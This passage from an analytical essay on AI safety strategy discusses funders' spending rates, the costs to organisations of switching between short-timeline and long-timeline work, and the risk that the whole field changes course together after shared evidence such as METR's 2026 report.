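The spending rates above assume no "fire alarm", the warning described earlier from which the funder would learn when AGI will arrive. To estimate how long such a warning would last, Cook imagined a leading company that has built AGI but is holding it back for safety reasons and asked how far behind a less cautious competitor would be. He guessed half a year, with a 90% range from one month to two years. He also guessed that the funder could spend about 10% of its money in that time, with a range from 1% to 50%.

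Cook expected this late spending to achieve little, because perhaps only a few researchers inside the company would have the access they needed, and the company might stop listening to outsiders. He assumed that doubling late research spending would raise output by only 3.5%. His model still gave the large gains reported earlier, 36% with six months' warning and 56% with a year's.

An alarm also makes it best to spend faster beforehand, which Cook and Corlouer thought readers might not expect. This is probably because work done before the alarm makes late work more productive. They assume that doubling the research done beforehand raises the output of late research by 23%. An organisation that hopes to be useful in the last six months therefore has good reason to do relevant work before then.

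The 36% and 56% depend on a part of the model with a known flaw. Research output is spending raised to a power, 0.3 in normal times and 0.05 after the alarm, and the lower power is meant to make spending after the alarm less productive. If spending is $400 million a year and is measured in millions, the outputs are 400^0.3 = 6.0 and 400^0.05 = 1.3, as intended. If it is measured in billions, they are 0.4^0.3 = 0.76 and 0.4^0.05 = 0.96, so spending after the alarm becomes more productive than normal spending. The model uses millions, so the effect has the right direction, but its size still depends on an arbitrary choice of unit.

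### How far to trust the spending rates

The model has about forty inputs that users can set. Cook estimated them himself and wrote that he had spent "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more". After publishing, he tried random combinations of inputs to find a spending schedule that worked well across many of them. The best fixed rate was 4–6% a year, and the best two-stage schedule was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. He used few samples and allowed for some spending after an alarm. These rates are far below the 25–35% of the short-timeline cases, but above the 3% or less that he and Corlouer thought the community was spending.

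The results also depend on what money is worth after AGI arrives. The funder in Cook and Corlouer's model gains nothing from leftover money, so it plans to spend everything. A simpler published model of the same problem gives leftover money some value if AGI turns out to be safe. In that model, the best spending rate peaks at about 3% a year if the median date for AGI is 2050, and is only 5% a year if AGI is about ten years away. The best rate was much higher in an earlier draft that gave leftover money no value. A funder who cares about other causes as well as AI safety should therefore spend more slowly than Cook and Corlouer's tables suggest.

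Their model assumes a single funder, so it ignores how other funders would react. If one funder spends faster, others may save more and leave the early projects to it. According to a detailed review of the model, including these reactions turns the problem into a game between funders, which is much harder to solve. The review also found mistakes large enough to make the model's exact figures unreliable. Cook replied that funders who care about AI risk share a goal, so treating them as one is a fair approximation. This was more plausible in 2022, when he and Corlouer could name two main funders.

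The model also holds returns to spending constant, whereas real funders were short of good projects in 2022 and expected to find more later. That would be a reason to save more, although funders can create some of those projects by spending now. Cook and Corlouer thought the model's biggest weakness was that it leaves out other people's safety research. This omission is most serious on long timelines, when governments and companies may do most of that research and the funder's own money would matter less.

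Some inputs to Cook's model are now badly out of date. Cook counted $32.3 billion of wealth in the effective altruism community, of which $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the collapsed exchange FTX. He assumed that this money would grow by 20% a year because of the community's growth since 2015, but without Bankman-Fried's fortune it had grown by only about 6% a year. Lower growth led to slower spending in the model. But Taylor and MacAskill expect investments in AI companies to make the AI safety community fairly rich if timelines are short, so the right figure today could be higher or lower than Cook's.

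He also estimated that the field had spent about $365 million on research and influence up to 2022, and used that figure to calculate the field's starting stocks. Coefficient Giving alone granted more than that for AI safety in 2025. A funder also has much less time before any given date than it had in 2022, as we saw with Cook's short timelines. A funder could reasonably keep the model's advice to spend faster when timelines shorten, but it would need to enter its own figures before using any of the percentages.

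### Sharing out the portfolio

Individual organisations don't have to copy the division of effort that is best for the field. Suppose each line of work takes the time of four people to manage and to keep up contacts (an invented figure). A ten-person organisation then has six people left to do the work if it has one line, but only two if it has two. The field can reach a 66% share for quick-payoff work with less overhead if two thirds of its organisations do only that work and the others do none of it.

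Which work each organisation should do then depends on what it is good at, even if they all agree about timelines. According to Wiblin, Ord accepted in his August interview that work for short timelines has special advantages but still wanted a balanced portfolio. He had written in March that funders, career advisers and community builders should consider the shape of the whole portfolio. They can do this better than a single research group because they see many organisations' plans and can support whatever is missing.

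## One large change or many small ones

An organisation that no longer thinks its current mix of work is right can pivot in one step or reweight gradually, moving a few people or part of its budget at a time. Which is better depends on how the time and money lost in switching grow with the size of the move, and on whether half a team can do half the work.

### Three forms of switching cost

If the output of each line of work grows with the square root of the effort put into it, an organisation can usefully divide its effort. Its ideal share of quick-payoff work is then 42% at *p* = 0.25 and 66% at *p* = 0.5, the same as for the field. If its belief rises from 0.25 to 0.5 and it keeps its share at 42%, it loses 0.53 units over two years. The table shows what it should do under three invented costs.

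| Form of the cost | Shares it should leave alone | What it does from 42% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 for any move | 45% to 85% | moves to 66% at once |
| 1 for moving the whole organisation, 0.1 for a tenth of it | 61% to 71% | moves to 61% and stops |
| 2.5 times the square of the share moved in a quarter | none | moves to 54%, 60%, 63% and so on |

A fixed cost is the same for a small move as for a large one, so an organisation that moves at all should go all the way to its ideal share. *Mean-Variance Portfolio Rebalancing with Transaction Costs* (Dybvig, 2005) gives this rule for an investor who pays one fixed charge per rebalancing. A fixed cost also makes it right to ignore quite large gaps between the current share and the ideal one. With a share of 50% instead of 42%, our organisation would gain only 0.23 from the full move, less than the 0.4 it would lose.

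With a proportional cost, the last part of the move is not worth making. Going from 61% to 66% would cost 0.05 and gain only 0.03, because the organisation is already close to its best division. Davis and Norman proved in 1990, in *Portfolio Selection with Transaction Costs*, that an investor who pays a fixed percentage on every trade should trade only at the edges of a no-trade region. *Optimal consumption and investment under transaction costs* (2016) explains that an investor who starts outside the region jumps to its nearest edge and afterwards trades only enough to stay inside.

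Dybvig points out that an earlier analysis mistakenly considered only whether a complete move to the ideal would be worth its cost. An organisation could easily make the same mistake. Suppose our organisation's share is 57% and the ideal is 66%. Moving all the way would cost slightly more than it gains, but moving to 61% would be worthwhile.

Many changes involve both a fixed loss and a loss proportional to the size of the move. *A Primer on Portfolio Choice with Small Transaction Costs* reports that the investor should then stop between the edge of the no-trade region and the ideal. If our organisation loses 0.1 for making any move and a further 0.01 for each percentage point moved, it should act only when its share is below about 50%, and then raise it to 61%.

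The third form of cost rises with speed. Moving 24 points in one quarter would cost 0.14, while moving 12 points in each of two quarters would cost 0.07 altogether. The organisation should therefore spread the move out, but not for too long, because it does the wrong mix of work in the meantime. Near the ideal, it loses about 1.25 times the square of the remaining gap each quarter. If the cost of moving is *c* times the square of the share moved, the best fraction *f* of the gap to close each quarter satisfies

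*f*² / (1 − *f*) = 1.25 / *c*.

With *c* = 2.5, *f* is one half. If moving were six times as costly, *f* would fall only to a quarter. In *Dynamic Trading with Predictable Returns and Transaction Costs*, Gârleanu and Pedersen (2013) derived this kind of rule for investors whose trades move prices against them. They chose squared costs partly because the problem then has an exact solution. In a test on commodity futures, their strategy earned about 20% more return per unit of risk, after costs, than the best rule that looked only one period ahead.

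### Aiming at a target that will move

Gârleanu and Pedersen also found that an investor should aim for a weighted average of today's ideal portfolio and the ideal portfolios they expect later. The investor should therefore give less weight to a signal that will fade quickly than to an equally strong one that will last.

*Optimal Trading Filters and the Value of Predictive Signals* (2026) gives a formula for an investor's target when a single signal is fading. If the signal fades as fast as the investor adjusts, the target should be half what it would be for a permanent signal. Suppose officials are drafting AI rules this year, and the case for a larger policy team will weaken as fast as the organisation can build one. If a permanent case would justify adding 24 percentage points to the share of policy work, the organisation should plan to add about 12.

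The same discount doesn't apply to a change in *p*. A well-formed belief already accounts for the chance that a jump in benchmark scores is temporary, and its expected future change is zero. An organisation that discounts its new belief again because "the excitement may pass" counts the same doubt twice.

### Closing a team, changing a hiring plan, changing a grant budget

Letting three people go takes leaders almost as long as letting eight go, because either way they have to explain the decision, settle contracts and reassure the remaining staff. If an organisation is going to close a team, it should usually close it completely, since cutting it in half would use up the same goodwill and might leave too few people to do the work.

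Some hiring costs are the same however many people are hired. *Adjustment Costs in Factor Demand* (Hamermesh and Pfann, 1996), a review of research on how firms change their staffing, gives the example of a university economics department, which advertises, sorts applications and sends interviewers to the annual conference whether it wants one new lecturer or six. Training costs grow with the number of recruits, and a small team that takes on many at once has too few people left to do its work.

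Accounting studies in their review estimate that replacing an average worker costs up to a year's pay, and that the cost is much higher for skilled staff than for unskilled. Estimates from economic statistics are under a quarter of annual pay. The higher figures are probably the better guide for an AI safety group because its researchers are highly skilled.

An organisation can change its mix of work when staff leave voluntarily. It has to fill the vacancies anyway, so recruiting for the other line of work costs little extra, and it can do this even when moving existing staff would not be worthwhile. This method is slow. Suppose a tenth of the staff leave each year and the organisation replaces everyone who leaves slow-building work with someone for quick-payoff work. If 42% of its staff do quick-payoff work at the start, that share would reach only 58% after three years, by which time transformative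 AI has arrived in the short world.

A grant budget is the easiest of the three to adjust. A funder can move small amounts between programmes, but the faster it expands a programme, the weaker the applications it has to accept. Closing half the gap between current and target spending each round is a sensible rule, though the right fraction depends on how many good applicants are waiting.

### How real employers adjust

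Economists long assumed that employers adjust their staff smoothly. According to Hamermesh and Pfann, the assumption goes back to a 1960 study of a paint manufacturer. The study used a cost that rises with the square of the change in staff as a "suitable first approximation", and later writers forgot that it was an approximation.

Hamermesh (1988), in *Labor Demand and the Structure of Adjustment Costs*, used monthly records from seven factories of one American company to test whether employment changes in large steps. The number of production workers stayed almost constant when output changed a little, but jumped when output changed a lot. The number of workers the company needed had to change by about 60% before it altered employment. A later study of airline mechanics found a threshold of only 5%.

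Hamermesh and Pfann reviewed studies that used quarterly or monthly records of individual firms, and every one rejected smooth and symmetrical adjustment. Adjustment had looked smooth in national statistics because many firms adjust in jumps at different times, and those jumps add up to a smooth curve.

This evidence comes from factories, airlines and similar employers, mostly in the 1970s and 1980s, so the thresholds are a poor guide to a research group. In a group of ten, moving one person moves 10% of the staff, so a 3% change is impossible. The evidence does suggest that some fixed cost is normal when moving people.

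### When half a team does less than half the work

So far, we have assumed that the first few people in a line of work achieve the most. A research team may instead need critical mass, because its members check each other's work, share equipment and cover different skills. We can represent this by letting output grow with the square of the effort:

(4 + 6*p*)*x*² + (8 − 6*p*)(1 − *x*)²,

where *x* is the share of quick-payoff work. At *p* = 1/3, either kind of work alone is worth 6 a year, and an even split is worth 6 × 0.25 + 6 × 0.25 = 3.

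With increasing returns, the division that makes marginal returns equal is the worst one, though it was the best when returns diminished. At *p* = 0.5, marginal returns are equal when quick-payoff work has a 42% share. The organisation then produces 2.9 a year, compared with 7 from quick-payoff work alone and 5 from slow-building work alone.

Gradual reweighting can therefore make an organisation worse off for years. Suppose it starts with only slow-building work at *p* = 0.5 and moves a tenth of its effort each quarter. Its yearly output falls from 5 to 2.9 and does not return to 5 until 83% of the effort has moved. Over the first nine quarters it produces 8.6 units, even with no switching cost. It would have produced 11.3 by staying put, or 11.8 by pivoting immediately, after subtracting a switching cost of 4.

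An organisation that judges each small step by its results would never complete the change. The first tenth of its effort moved to the new work produces almost nothing, so the staff conclude that the new work is a failure and return to the old work.

Squared returns are an extreme assumption. If output grows with effort to the power *r*, splitting effort evenly at break-even is worth 2^(1 − *r*) times as much as putting it all into either line. That is 1.41 times for *r* = 0.5, 0.71 times for *r* = 1.5 and 0.5 times for *r* = 2. Real teams probably have rising returns while they are very small and diminishing returns later, so it is useful to estimate how many people the new line needs before it works properly.

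### The case for reweighting and the case for a pivot

Reweighting in small steps reduces how much an organisation moves when its estimate rises and then falls back. *Optimal Trading with Linear and (small) Non-Linear Costs* (2015) explains that an investor whose trading costs grow with the square of trade size holds a moving average of their trading signal, weighted towards recent values. Over the six readings that took *p* from 0.25 to 0.57 and back to 0.25, an organisation that set its share to the ideal after each reading would move it 91 percentage points in total, while one that closed half the gap each time would move it 39.

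Small errors in the shares do little harm, as we saw for the field. In *Capital Market Equilibrium with Transaction Costs*, Constantinides (2005, first published in 1986) found that investors respond to high transaction costs by trading much less often and in smaller amounts, and lose little by doing so.

The best argument for dividing effort is that it avoids putting everything into the wrong kind of work, but the strength of that argument depends heavily on returns to scale. The table shows the value of a year's work in each world for an organisation that puts 66% of its effort into quick-payoff work and for the two pure strategies.

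| Invented value of a year's work | Short world | Long world |
|---|---|---|
| Quick-payoff work only | 10 | 4 |
| Slow-building work only | 2 | 8 |
| 66% quick-payoff, square-root returns | 9.3 | 7.9 |
| 66% quick-payoff, squared returns | 4.6 | 2.7 |

The divided organisation does nearly as well as the best pure strategy in either world when returns are diminishing, but does badly in both when they are squared.

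A pivot gives the new work enough people from the start. It is also easier to explain to funders, officials and job applicants, who can grasp that a group now advises AI companies more easily than that it is part policy team and part school. A single change is also over quickly for the staff. If a group moves two posts every quarter, its staff may spend a year wondering whose post is next, and the best of them can leave most easily.

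Speed matters most if timelines are short. Closing half the gap each quarter still leaves an eighth of it after nine months, and relying on staff departures takes far longer. But if a pivot proves mistaken, the whole change was wrong, and the organisation can only correct it with another pivot. The case for a pivot is therefore strong when critical mass matters and the organisation's belief is well outside its range of inaction, and much weaker when the belief has only just left that range.

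### Pilots, retained capacity and work for both worlds

A pilot team tests whether the organisation can do the new work. As we found earlier, an organisation with an even chance of becoming competent at policy work should switch if *p* is at least 0.67. Suppose a three-month pilot uses resources worth 0.5 and shows for certain whether the organisation would become competent. At *p* = 0.6, switching immediately has an expected value of −0.8 over two years, while running the pilot and switching only if it succeeds has an expected value of 0.3. The pilot is worth running whenever *p* is above 0.57.

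A small pilot is harder to interpret when the work needs a critical mass of people. Suppose a team of two would succeed half the time if the full group could do the work, and one time in ten if it could not (invented figures again). A success raises the chance that the full group could do the work from 50% to 83%, but a failure lowers it only to 36%. A better pilot might use more people for a shorter time, or lend two people to an organisation that already has a full team.

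Keeping some capacity makes a pivot easier to undo. A training programme that closes can keep one teacher, its course materials and its university contacts. Suppose this cuts the cost of returning from 8 to 2, while the cost of moving stays at 4. The earlier formula for the range of inaction then gives 0.13–0.54 instead of 0.08–0.59, so the organisation can leave sooner and come back sooner. In a group of ten, keeping the teacher means losing policy work worth at most 0.7 a year, or 1.4 over two years. Since returning would cost 6 less, this is worthwhile if the chance of having to return is above about 23%.

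An organisation can also keep some of its resources easy to move. Dybvig describes investors who correct small imbalances with futures, which are contracts that track share prices and are cheap to trade. They trade the shares themselves only when the imbalance is large. A research organisation could similarly shift the time of contractors, secondees and visiting researchers first, and change permanent posts only if the evidence persisted.

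Some work is useful on either timeline, like the American government policy work that Delaney thinks matters on nearly all timelines. Suppose such work is worth 5.5 a year in both worlds. It is never the best single choice in our example, since one of the two specialised kinds is worth at least 6 a year at any belief. But over the eighteen months of the six readings, it would have produced 8.3 units without any switch. The organisation that followed its range of inaction and pivoted once produced about 5.3 after subtracting its switching cost. One that did slow-building work throughout produced 8.6, so flexible work has to be nearly as good as specialised work to be worth choosing for its stability.

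### A ten-person group and a funder

Under the rules, a small group and a large funder with the same beliefs should behave very differently. *Optimal Consumption and Investment with Fixed and Proportional Transaction Costs* (2016) found that fixed costs matter most for poorer investors and proportional costs for richer ones. If planning a change of strategy takes two people three months, that is 5% of a year's work for a group of ten and 0.25% for an organisation of two hundred.

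We can estimate how large an organisation must be before it should divide its effort. As in the last section, suppose each line of work takes four people's time to manage, and output grows with the square root of the number of people left to do the work.

| *p* | Smallest staff for which two lines are better than one |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 14 |
| 1/3 | 13 |
| 0.5 | 16 |
| 0.8 | 39 |

A group of ten should pursue a single line of work at every belief in the table. At *p* = 0.5, splitting between two lines would reduce its output by 29%. It should therefore choose between staying and pivoting, using its range of inaction to decide. For some protection against being wrong, it can stay in touch with one old contact or choose projects with some use in both worlds.

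An organisation of twenty people with *p* near 0.5 can divide its effort between two lines of work, but if *p* rose to 0.8 it would have to concentrate again. It would move staff to the larger line for a while and then close the smaller one, since a line of two or three people still needs managers.

The funder can support both quick-payoff and slower work without splitting each team between them. Suppose it supports twenty teams of ten people, with eight teams in quick-payoff work, and *p* rises to 0.5, where the ideal number of quick-payoff teams is thirteen. It should move whole teams instead of giving every team a small policy project.

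A team loses about the same amount however much it changes, but the funder's total loss is proportional to the number of teams it moves. The funder should therefore stop when moving another team would add less than that team loses by changing. A ninth quick-payoff team would add 4.1 units over two years, a tenth 3.3, a twelfth 1.6 and a thirteenth 0.7. If the funder moves teams in the middle of a grant and each loses 4 units, only one move is worthwhile. If it waits until grants end and the loss falls to 1 unit, four moves are worthwhile.

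With two-year grants spread evenly, six of the twelve slow-building grants end each year, so the funder could move those four teams in about eight months without breaking any agreement. The teams would bear nearly all of the loss from a move, so a funder that considers only its own loss, which is close to zero, would move five teams at once and might move them back after the next reading that suggests slow timelines.

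## What happens when the whole field changes course together

A funder that supports twenty teams can move some of them to a new strategy and leave the rest where they are. Organisations that decide separately have nobody to split them up this way. If they all hold the same belief about timelines and follow the same rule, they will all change strategy at once, which we call correlated switching. A rule that is sound for each organisation can then produce a bad result for the field.

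### Twenty organisations with one threshold

Suppose twenty organisations do slow-building work, and each will pivot when *p* reaches 0.5, the threshold we found for a two-year horizon and a switching cost of 4. They read the same reports, so they all pivot in the same quarter. If returns follow a square root, the field's work is now worth 7 a year on average, 19% less than the 8.6 it would be worth under the best division of the field.

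| Organisations that pivot | Average value a year | Shortfall from the best division | Total over two years, after switching costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 42% | 200 |
| 9 | 8.4 | 2% | 300 |
| 13 | 8.6 | under 0.1% | 292 |
| 18 | 8.2 | 4% | 257 |
| 19 | 7.9 | 8% | 242 |
| 20 | 7.0 | 19% | 200 |

Each organisation compared 7 units of output a year with 5 and found a gain just large enough to justify the pivot, but did not account for what the others would do. The ninth pivot adds more to the field's output than is lost in switching. The fourteenth slightly reduces the field's output, and the twentieth closes the last slow-building team and reduces the field's output by nearly 38 units over two years. After subtracting the losses from switching, the field is no better off with twenty pivots than with none.

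If the organisations' limits differ, so that only thirteen of them pivot at 0.5, nearly all of the yearly loss disappears. The best division has about 8 quick-payoff organisations at *p* = 0.25, 10 at 1/3, 13 at 0.5 and 18 at 0.8. If the limits were spread to match, each organisation would make one complete pivot and the field would reweight gradually, much as Hamermesh and Pfann found for employers.

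Real organisations have different limits. A training programme with university partners loses more by changing strategy than a think tank that can write its next report on another subject. Shared evidence is therefore most harmful when organisations also have similar skills and would lose similar amounts by switching.

### Why organisations reach the same view together

AI safety organisations draw on the same few public measures. Naam points out that other well-known charts of an approaching AI take-off often rely on METR's data on task length. Because of Anthropic's redactions, readers of METR's report could not redo its judgement and could only accept or discount it. Organisations that accept it share whatever mistakes it contains.

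People also defer to those they think know more. The computer scientist and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton had been saying that AI might become smarter than people within ten years. Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026) describes how he changed his message in November after hearing lectures by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who thought it might happen within 18 months. Hinton planned to tell the leaders of the European Union this two days later. His deference may have been sensible, because Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and probably knows more about current systems. But an official who hears the same figure from both men has heard only one independent judgement.

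Shared funders also link organisations' strategies. Coefficient Giving's $400 million of AI safety grants in 2025 went to many of the field's organisations, and a change in its priorities affects all of its grantees at once. An organisation that needs its next grant may act on a funder's timelines even if it disagrees with them.

### Information cascades

Organisations can also copy each other even when each has its own evidence. Abhijit Banerjee explained how in a 1992 paper, as did Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch in another that year. In their models, people decide in turn, and each sees what earlier people chose but not what they knew. After a few choices in the same direction, it becomes rational for the next person to ignore their own information and follow, which Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch called an informational cascade.

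Banerjee described a hundred people choosing between two restaurants, A and B. General opinion slightly favours A, but 99 of the hundred have private information in favour of B. If the one person with information for A chooses first, the second person sees that choice and treats it as cancelling their own information, so they follow general opinion and also choose A. Everyone else then does the same, despite having information in favour of B.

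A cascade can arise in our example if every organisation starts at *p* = 1/3, the break-even belief, and can change strategy at no cost. Each organisation interviews people at AI companies and gets one private reading, as reliable as the quarterly readings we used earlier.

- The first organisation gets a fast reading, which raises *p* to 1/2, and chooses quick-payoff work.
- The second also gets a fast reading. It infers the first one's reading from its choice, reaches *p* = 2/3 and chooses the same.
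- The third gets a slow reading. This lowers *p* from 2/3 to 1/2, which is still above break-even, so it too chooses quick-payoff work.
- The fourth learns nothing from the third's choice, because the third would have chosen quick-payoff work whatever its reading. It faces the same decision and follows too.

A cascade begins as soon as one kind of reading leads the other by two. In the world with long timelines, this sends nearly all the organisations into quick-payoff work one time in five. On average, the outcome depends on fewer than four of the twenty readings. If the organisations had pooled all twenty, a majority would have pointed to the wrong world only 4% of the time, with a tie in another 5%.

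Bikhchandani and his co-authors also showed that cascades are fragile because they rest on little information. In the example, one slow public reading would make the next organisation follow its own evidence again, so a field in a cascade can reverse as suddenly as it moved.

AI safety organisations usually publish their reasons, so a pure cascade is less likely than in a model where people see only each other's choices. The November reactions to METR's report look more like a common response to one piece of evidence than a cascade. The risk of a cascade is greater when people repeat a conclusion without its source, or when those who know the reasons cannot disclose them.

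### How many independent judgements there are

Agreement among twenty organisations amounts to twenty separate pieces of evidence only if their errors are independent.

Suppose that *n* organisations each estimate the date of transformative AI with the same error variance σ², and that the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The average of their estimates has variance σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*. An average of *m* independent estimates would have variance σ²/*m*. If we set these equal, the effective number of independent judgements is

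*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

Twenty organisations with a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.9 independent judgements, and with a correlation of 0.2 they count as 4.2. Adding more organisations hardly helps, because *m* can never exceed 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, even a hundred organisations count as only about 2.

The correlation in the formula is between organisations' errors, so it is no problem if twenty organisations agree because each has worked out the right answer separately. Nobody seems to have measured this correlation for AI safety organisations, so 0.5 and 0.2 are only illustrations. But a low correlation is hard to believe when most of a field cites one report.

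### What philosophers of science found

Philosophers of science have studied a similar problem. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), Philip Kitcher imagined a group of chemists choosing between two methods for discovering the structure of a molecule. If each chemist simply wants to use the better method, they will all choose the one that looks more promising, but the group would be more likely to find the structure if a few of them tried the other.

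Kitcher argued that less noble motives could solve this problem. A chemist who wants the prize for the discovery should consider how many rivals are using each method. Once the better method is crowded enough, the neglected one offers a better chance of winning.

This works well in our example. Suppose each organisation chooses the line of work in which its share of the credit will be largest, and organisations in the same line share its credit equally. At *p* = 0.5, each quick-payoff organisation gets credit in proportion to 7/√*x* and each slow-building one in proportion to 5/√(1 − *x*). These are equal at *x* = 66%, which is exactly the best division. The match is exact only when returns follow a power of effort, such as the square root, but the effect generally has the same direction. Funders could use it by giving extra credit to good work in lines that few others pursue.

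Kevin Zollman studied how much scientists should tell each other. In his simulations, published in 2007 and 2010, scientists choose between an old treatment whose success rate they know and a new one that is in fact slightly better. Each begins with a random opinion of the new treatment. In each round, those who think it better try it on some patients, and everyone uses Bayes' rule to update their belief based on their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to. If everyone gives up the new treatment, no more evidence about it appears and the group is stuck with the old one.

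Groups in which everyone saw all the results settled sooner, but they were more likely to settle on the worse treatment. A run of unlucky results reached the whole group at once, and everyone abandoned the new treatment. When each scientist heard only from a few neighbours, some kept testing it long enough for better results to appear.

Zollman's historical case was the bacterial theory of stomach ulcers. Most researchers dropped the theory after a large study in 1954 failed to find bacteria, and returned to it only after work in the 1980s showed that it was largely right. Zollman also found that very strong initial opinions could preserve diversity, but that combining them with limited communication made it last indefinitely, so the group never agreed on the truth. He concluded that diversity should be temporary.

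Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor (2017) later reran the model over a wider range of settings and found that less communication helps only when the problem is hard, meaning the treatments are almost equally good, the trials are small and there are few scientists. Otherwise, full communication does as well and is faster. Daniel Frey and Dunja Šešelja then changed several of the model's assumptions and found that the effect of communication depended heavily on the conditions.

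AI safety fits the hard case in some respects, since it is a small field with noisy results. But Zollman's mechanism doesn't apply to timelines. AI companies release new models whatever safety organisations do, so evidence about the pace of progress will keep arriving even if everyone stops preparing for long timelines. The mechanism does apply to evidence about which kinds of safety work succeed, because that evidence appears only if someone does the work.

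Suppose, as in our earlier pilot, that a small team succeeds half the time when an approach is sound. If one team tries each approach and the whole field gives up after a failure, the field abandons half of the sound ones. If three teams try each approach before hearing each other's results, and the field gives up only when all three fail, it abandons one in eight. The field has to fund two more pilots per approach, but the pilots are small.

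### January 2025 and November 2026

People in AI safety have called more than once for the whole field to change course. In early 2025, some argued that recent events had made many AI governance strategies, and some technical ones, obsolete. They pointed to shorter timelines, the new Trump presidency, OpenAI's o1 models, which work better when given longer to run, and a cheap rival from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They wanted people to give less weight to plans that would take several years, and thought that even a 30% chance of AGI within four years could justify making short timelines a top priority.

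Much of their advice was to communicate publicly, build contacts in the Trump administration and take jobs at leading AI companies. Critics replied that recent events counted against some of this advice, because open models had moved closer to the best private ones and researchers outside the companies often seemed better placed than those inside. Forecasts then moved later before moving earlier again, so an organisation that had changed strategy in January 2025 because of timelines alone would have had reason to doubt its decision within the year.

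The reaction to METR's report was larger. By 9 November 2026, four days after METR published it, thezvi observed that it had moved many people to shorter timelines. The AI Futures Project's authors all moved the next day, and Jurkovic followed on 13 November. According to thezvi, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030, though earlier in the year he had thought it was most of a decade away.

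In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) put the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows development. He thought most nontechnical people in AI safety were doing work that was unlikely to pay off within 6 to 12 months. He said they should probably switch to one of three campaigns for a pause or drastic slowdown: pressing the AI companies directly, lobbying California's government, or lobbying the federal government if an incident much worse than the Hugging Face attack occurred. He wanted some people to keep working on alignment, which aims to give AI systems the right goals, and control, which aims to limit the harm if they have the wrong ones. This hedges against the campaigns failing, rather than against AI arriving late.

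At the end of the month, the career adviser 80,000 Hours joined in when Rodriguez, in *It's still up to us in 2027*, asked everyone who could work on AI safety to make a plan that week and apply for several jobs before Christmas. She repeated three priorities from Claire Zabel, who leads Coefficient Giving's work on short timelines: influencing AI companies, influencing policy that can move very fast, and doing safety research that produces results quickly. Zabel had also calculated that if one year is left and a career change takes three months, waiting one month wastes more than a tenth of the nine useful months that remain.

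Rodriguez disclosed that Coefficient Giving is one of the biggest funders of 80,000 Hours and also funds some of the groups she recommended. So potential recruits heard the funder's view of priorities from an adviser it funds, which directed some of them to organisations it also funds. The advice may still be right, but a recruit who heard the same three priorities from the adviser, the funder and the employer should not treat them as three independent opinions.

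Rodriguez was also mainly addressing people outside the field, some of whom work on global health or animal welfare. If newcomers fill the jobs that produce results quickly, the share of short-timeline work rises, no team whose work builds slowly has to close, and the field avoids the worst cases in our table. Jurkovic's advice to people already in AI safety is closer to correlated switching.

METR's report wasn't the only cause of the rush. 80,000 Hours' *Archive* (2026) shows that on 22 October, two weeks before the report, Wiblin was urging staff at AI companies to move immediately if events had overtaken their projects.

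Tadepalli and Naam, however, disputed the timelines, and thezvi, who shared much of the alarm, told readers to be ready for a 2029 in which things still look mostly normal. Nobody seems to have counted how many organisations changed their work, so the November record is evidence that beliefs and advice were correlated, but only weak evidence that organisations changed strategy together.

### How uniform the field is

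The consultant and writer Anton Leicht has made the most detailed case that AI safety is a monoculture, at least in policy. In *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch*, he traces this uniformity to the field's origins. A few funders, above all Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and for a time FTX, decided which organisations to start. Recruits came through a few routes, mostly from major English-speaking universities. Leaders knew each other well and often deferred to the same people, and new organisations copied the designs of successful ones. As a result, he says, safety organisations act in "lockstep", and once some adopt a policy, nearly all do.

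He worries mainly that outsiders see one movement, so when one organisation's gamble fails, all of them suffer politically. His example is SB 1047, a Californian bill to regulate the most advanced AI models. Some organisations pushed hard for it, and most of the movement suffered when the effort backfired. Our example leaves out this further drawback of moving together.

Leicht concedes that there may be more private disagreement than outsiders see. Some researchers reject the charge of monoculture more firmly. They came to AI safety from other fields without having read the usual texts, or they agree with only parts of the arguments by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky that attracted many early members. The public quarrels of autumn 2026 also suggest that the field is not a simple monoculture.

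The two sides may be describing different things. Researchers can disagree about why AI is dangerous while their employers depend on the same funder and watch the same charts. The shared funder and charts matter more than those disagreements in determining whether organisations change strategy together.

The field's views on strategy can also shift without new evidence on timelines. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, contrasts working for a global pause in AI development with preparing for a continued race, in which companies that take the dangers seriously would use whatever lead they have for safety research just before building superintelligence. He writes that the conventional wisdom favoured preparing for a continued race until about 2023, then moved towards a pause. He thinks this move was right at first, but that "the pendulum has swung too far", and says some newcomers don't know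 that anyone ever considered the alternative to a pause.

### When moving together is right

If the evidence is strong enough, the best division of organisations is lopsided. When all twenty organisations in the example do quick-payoff work, the field loses 19% at *p* = 0.5, 6% at *p* = 0.8 and under 3% at *p* = 0.95. Someone as confident as Jurkovic or Rodriguez should therefore worry less about correlated switching than someone near break-even, but should still ask how much of that confidence comes from other people who read the same report.

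Moving together can also be better when returns to effort rise with scale. In the squared case, a division of thirteen to seven at *p* = 0.5 is worth 3.6 a year, compared with 7 for quick-payoff work alone. A campaign for a law may be like this, because winning half the votes needed to pass it achieves little.

In *The Flood*, Leicht rejects this argument for one well-funded political strategy when it is applied to AI safety. He thinks money is most useful for getting politicians to care about AI safety at all, and that once a message has champions, spending more on it adds little. He cites a New York primary in which safety-minded donors backed Alex Bores and a rival network spent heavily against him. He doubts that even $19 million could have won it. He also thinks a single visible camp is an easy target, so the movement needs "a roster of uncorrelated bets".

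One case can't settle how returns behave, and the opposition's spending may have mattered more than the concentration. But organisations can still use Leicht's argument by checking whether a campaign needs a certain number of supporters. If it does, they should join until it has them, and later arrivals should work on something else.

### When parts of a portfolio work against each other

The case for dividing effort among strategies assumes that each strategy helps the others, or at least doesn't harm them. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital currency, once supported a portfolio of many AI safety strategies but later decided that such a portfolio could be dangerous.

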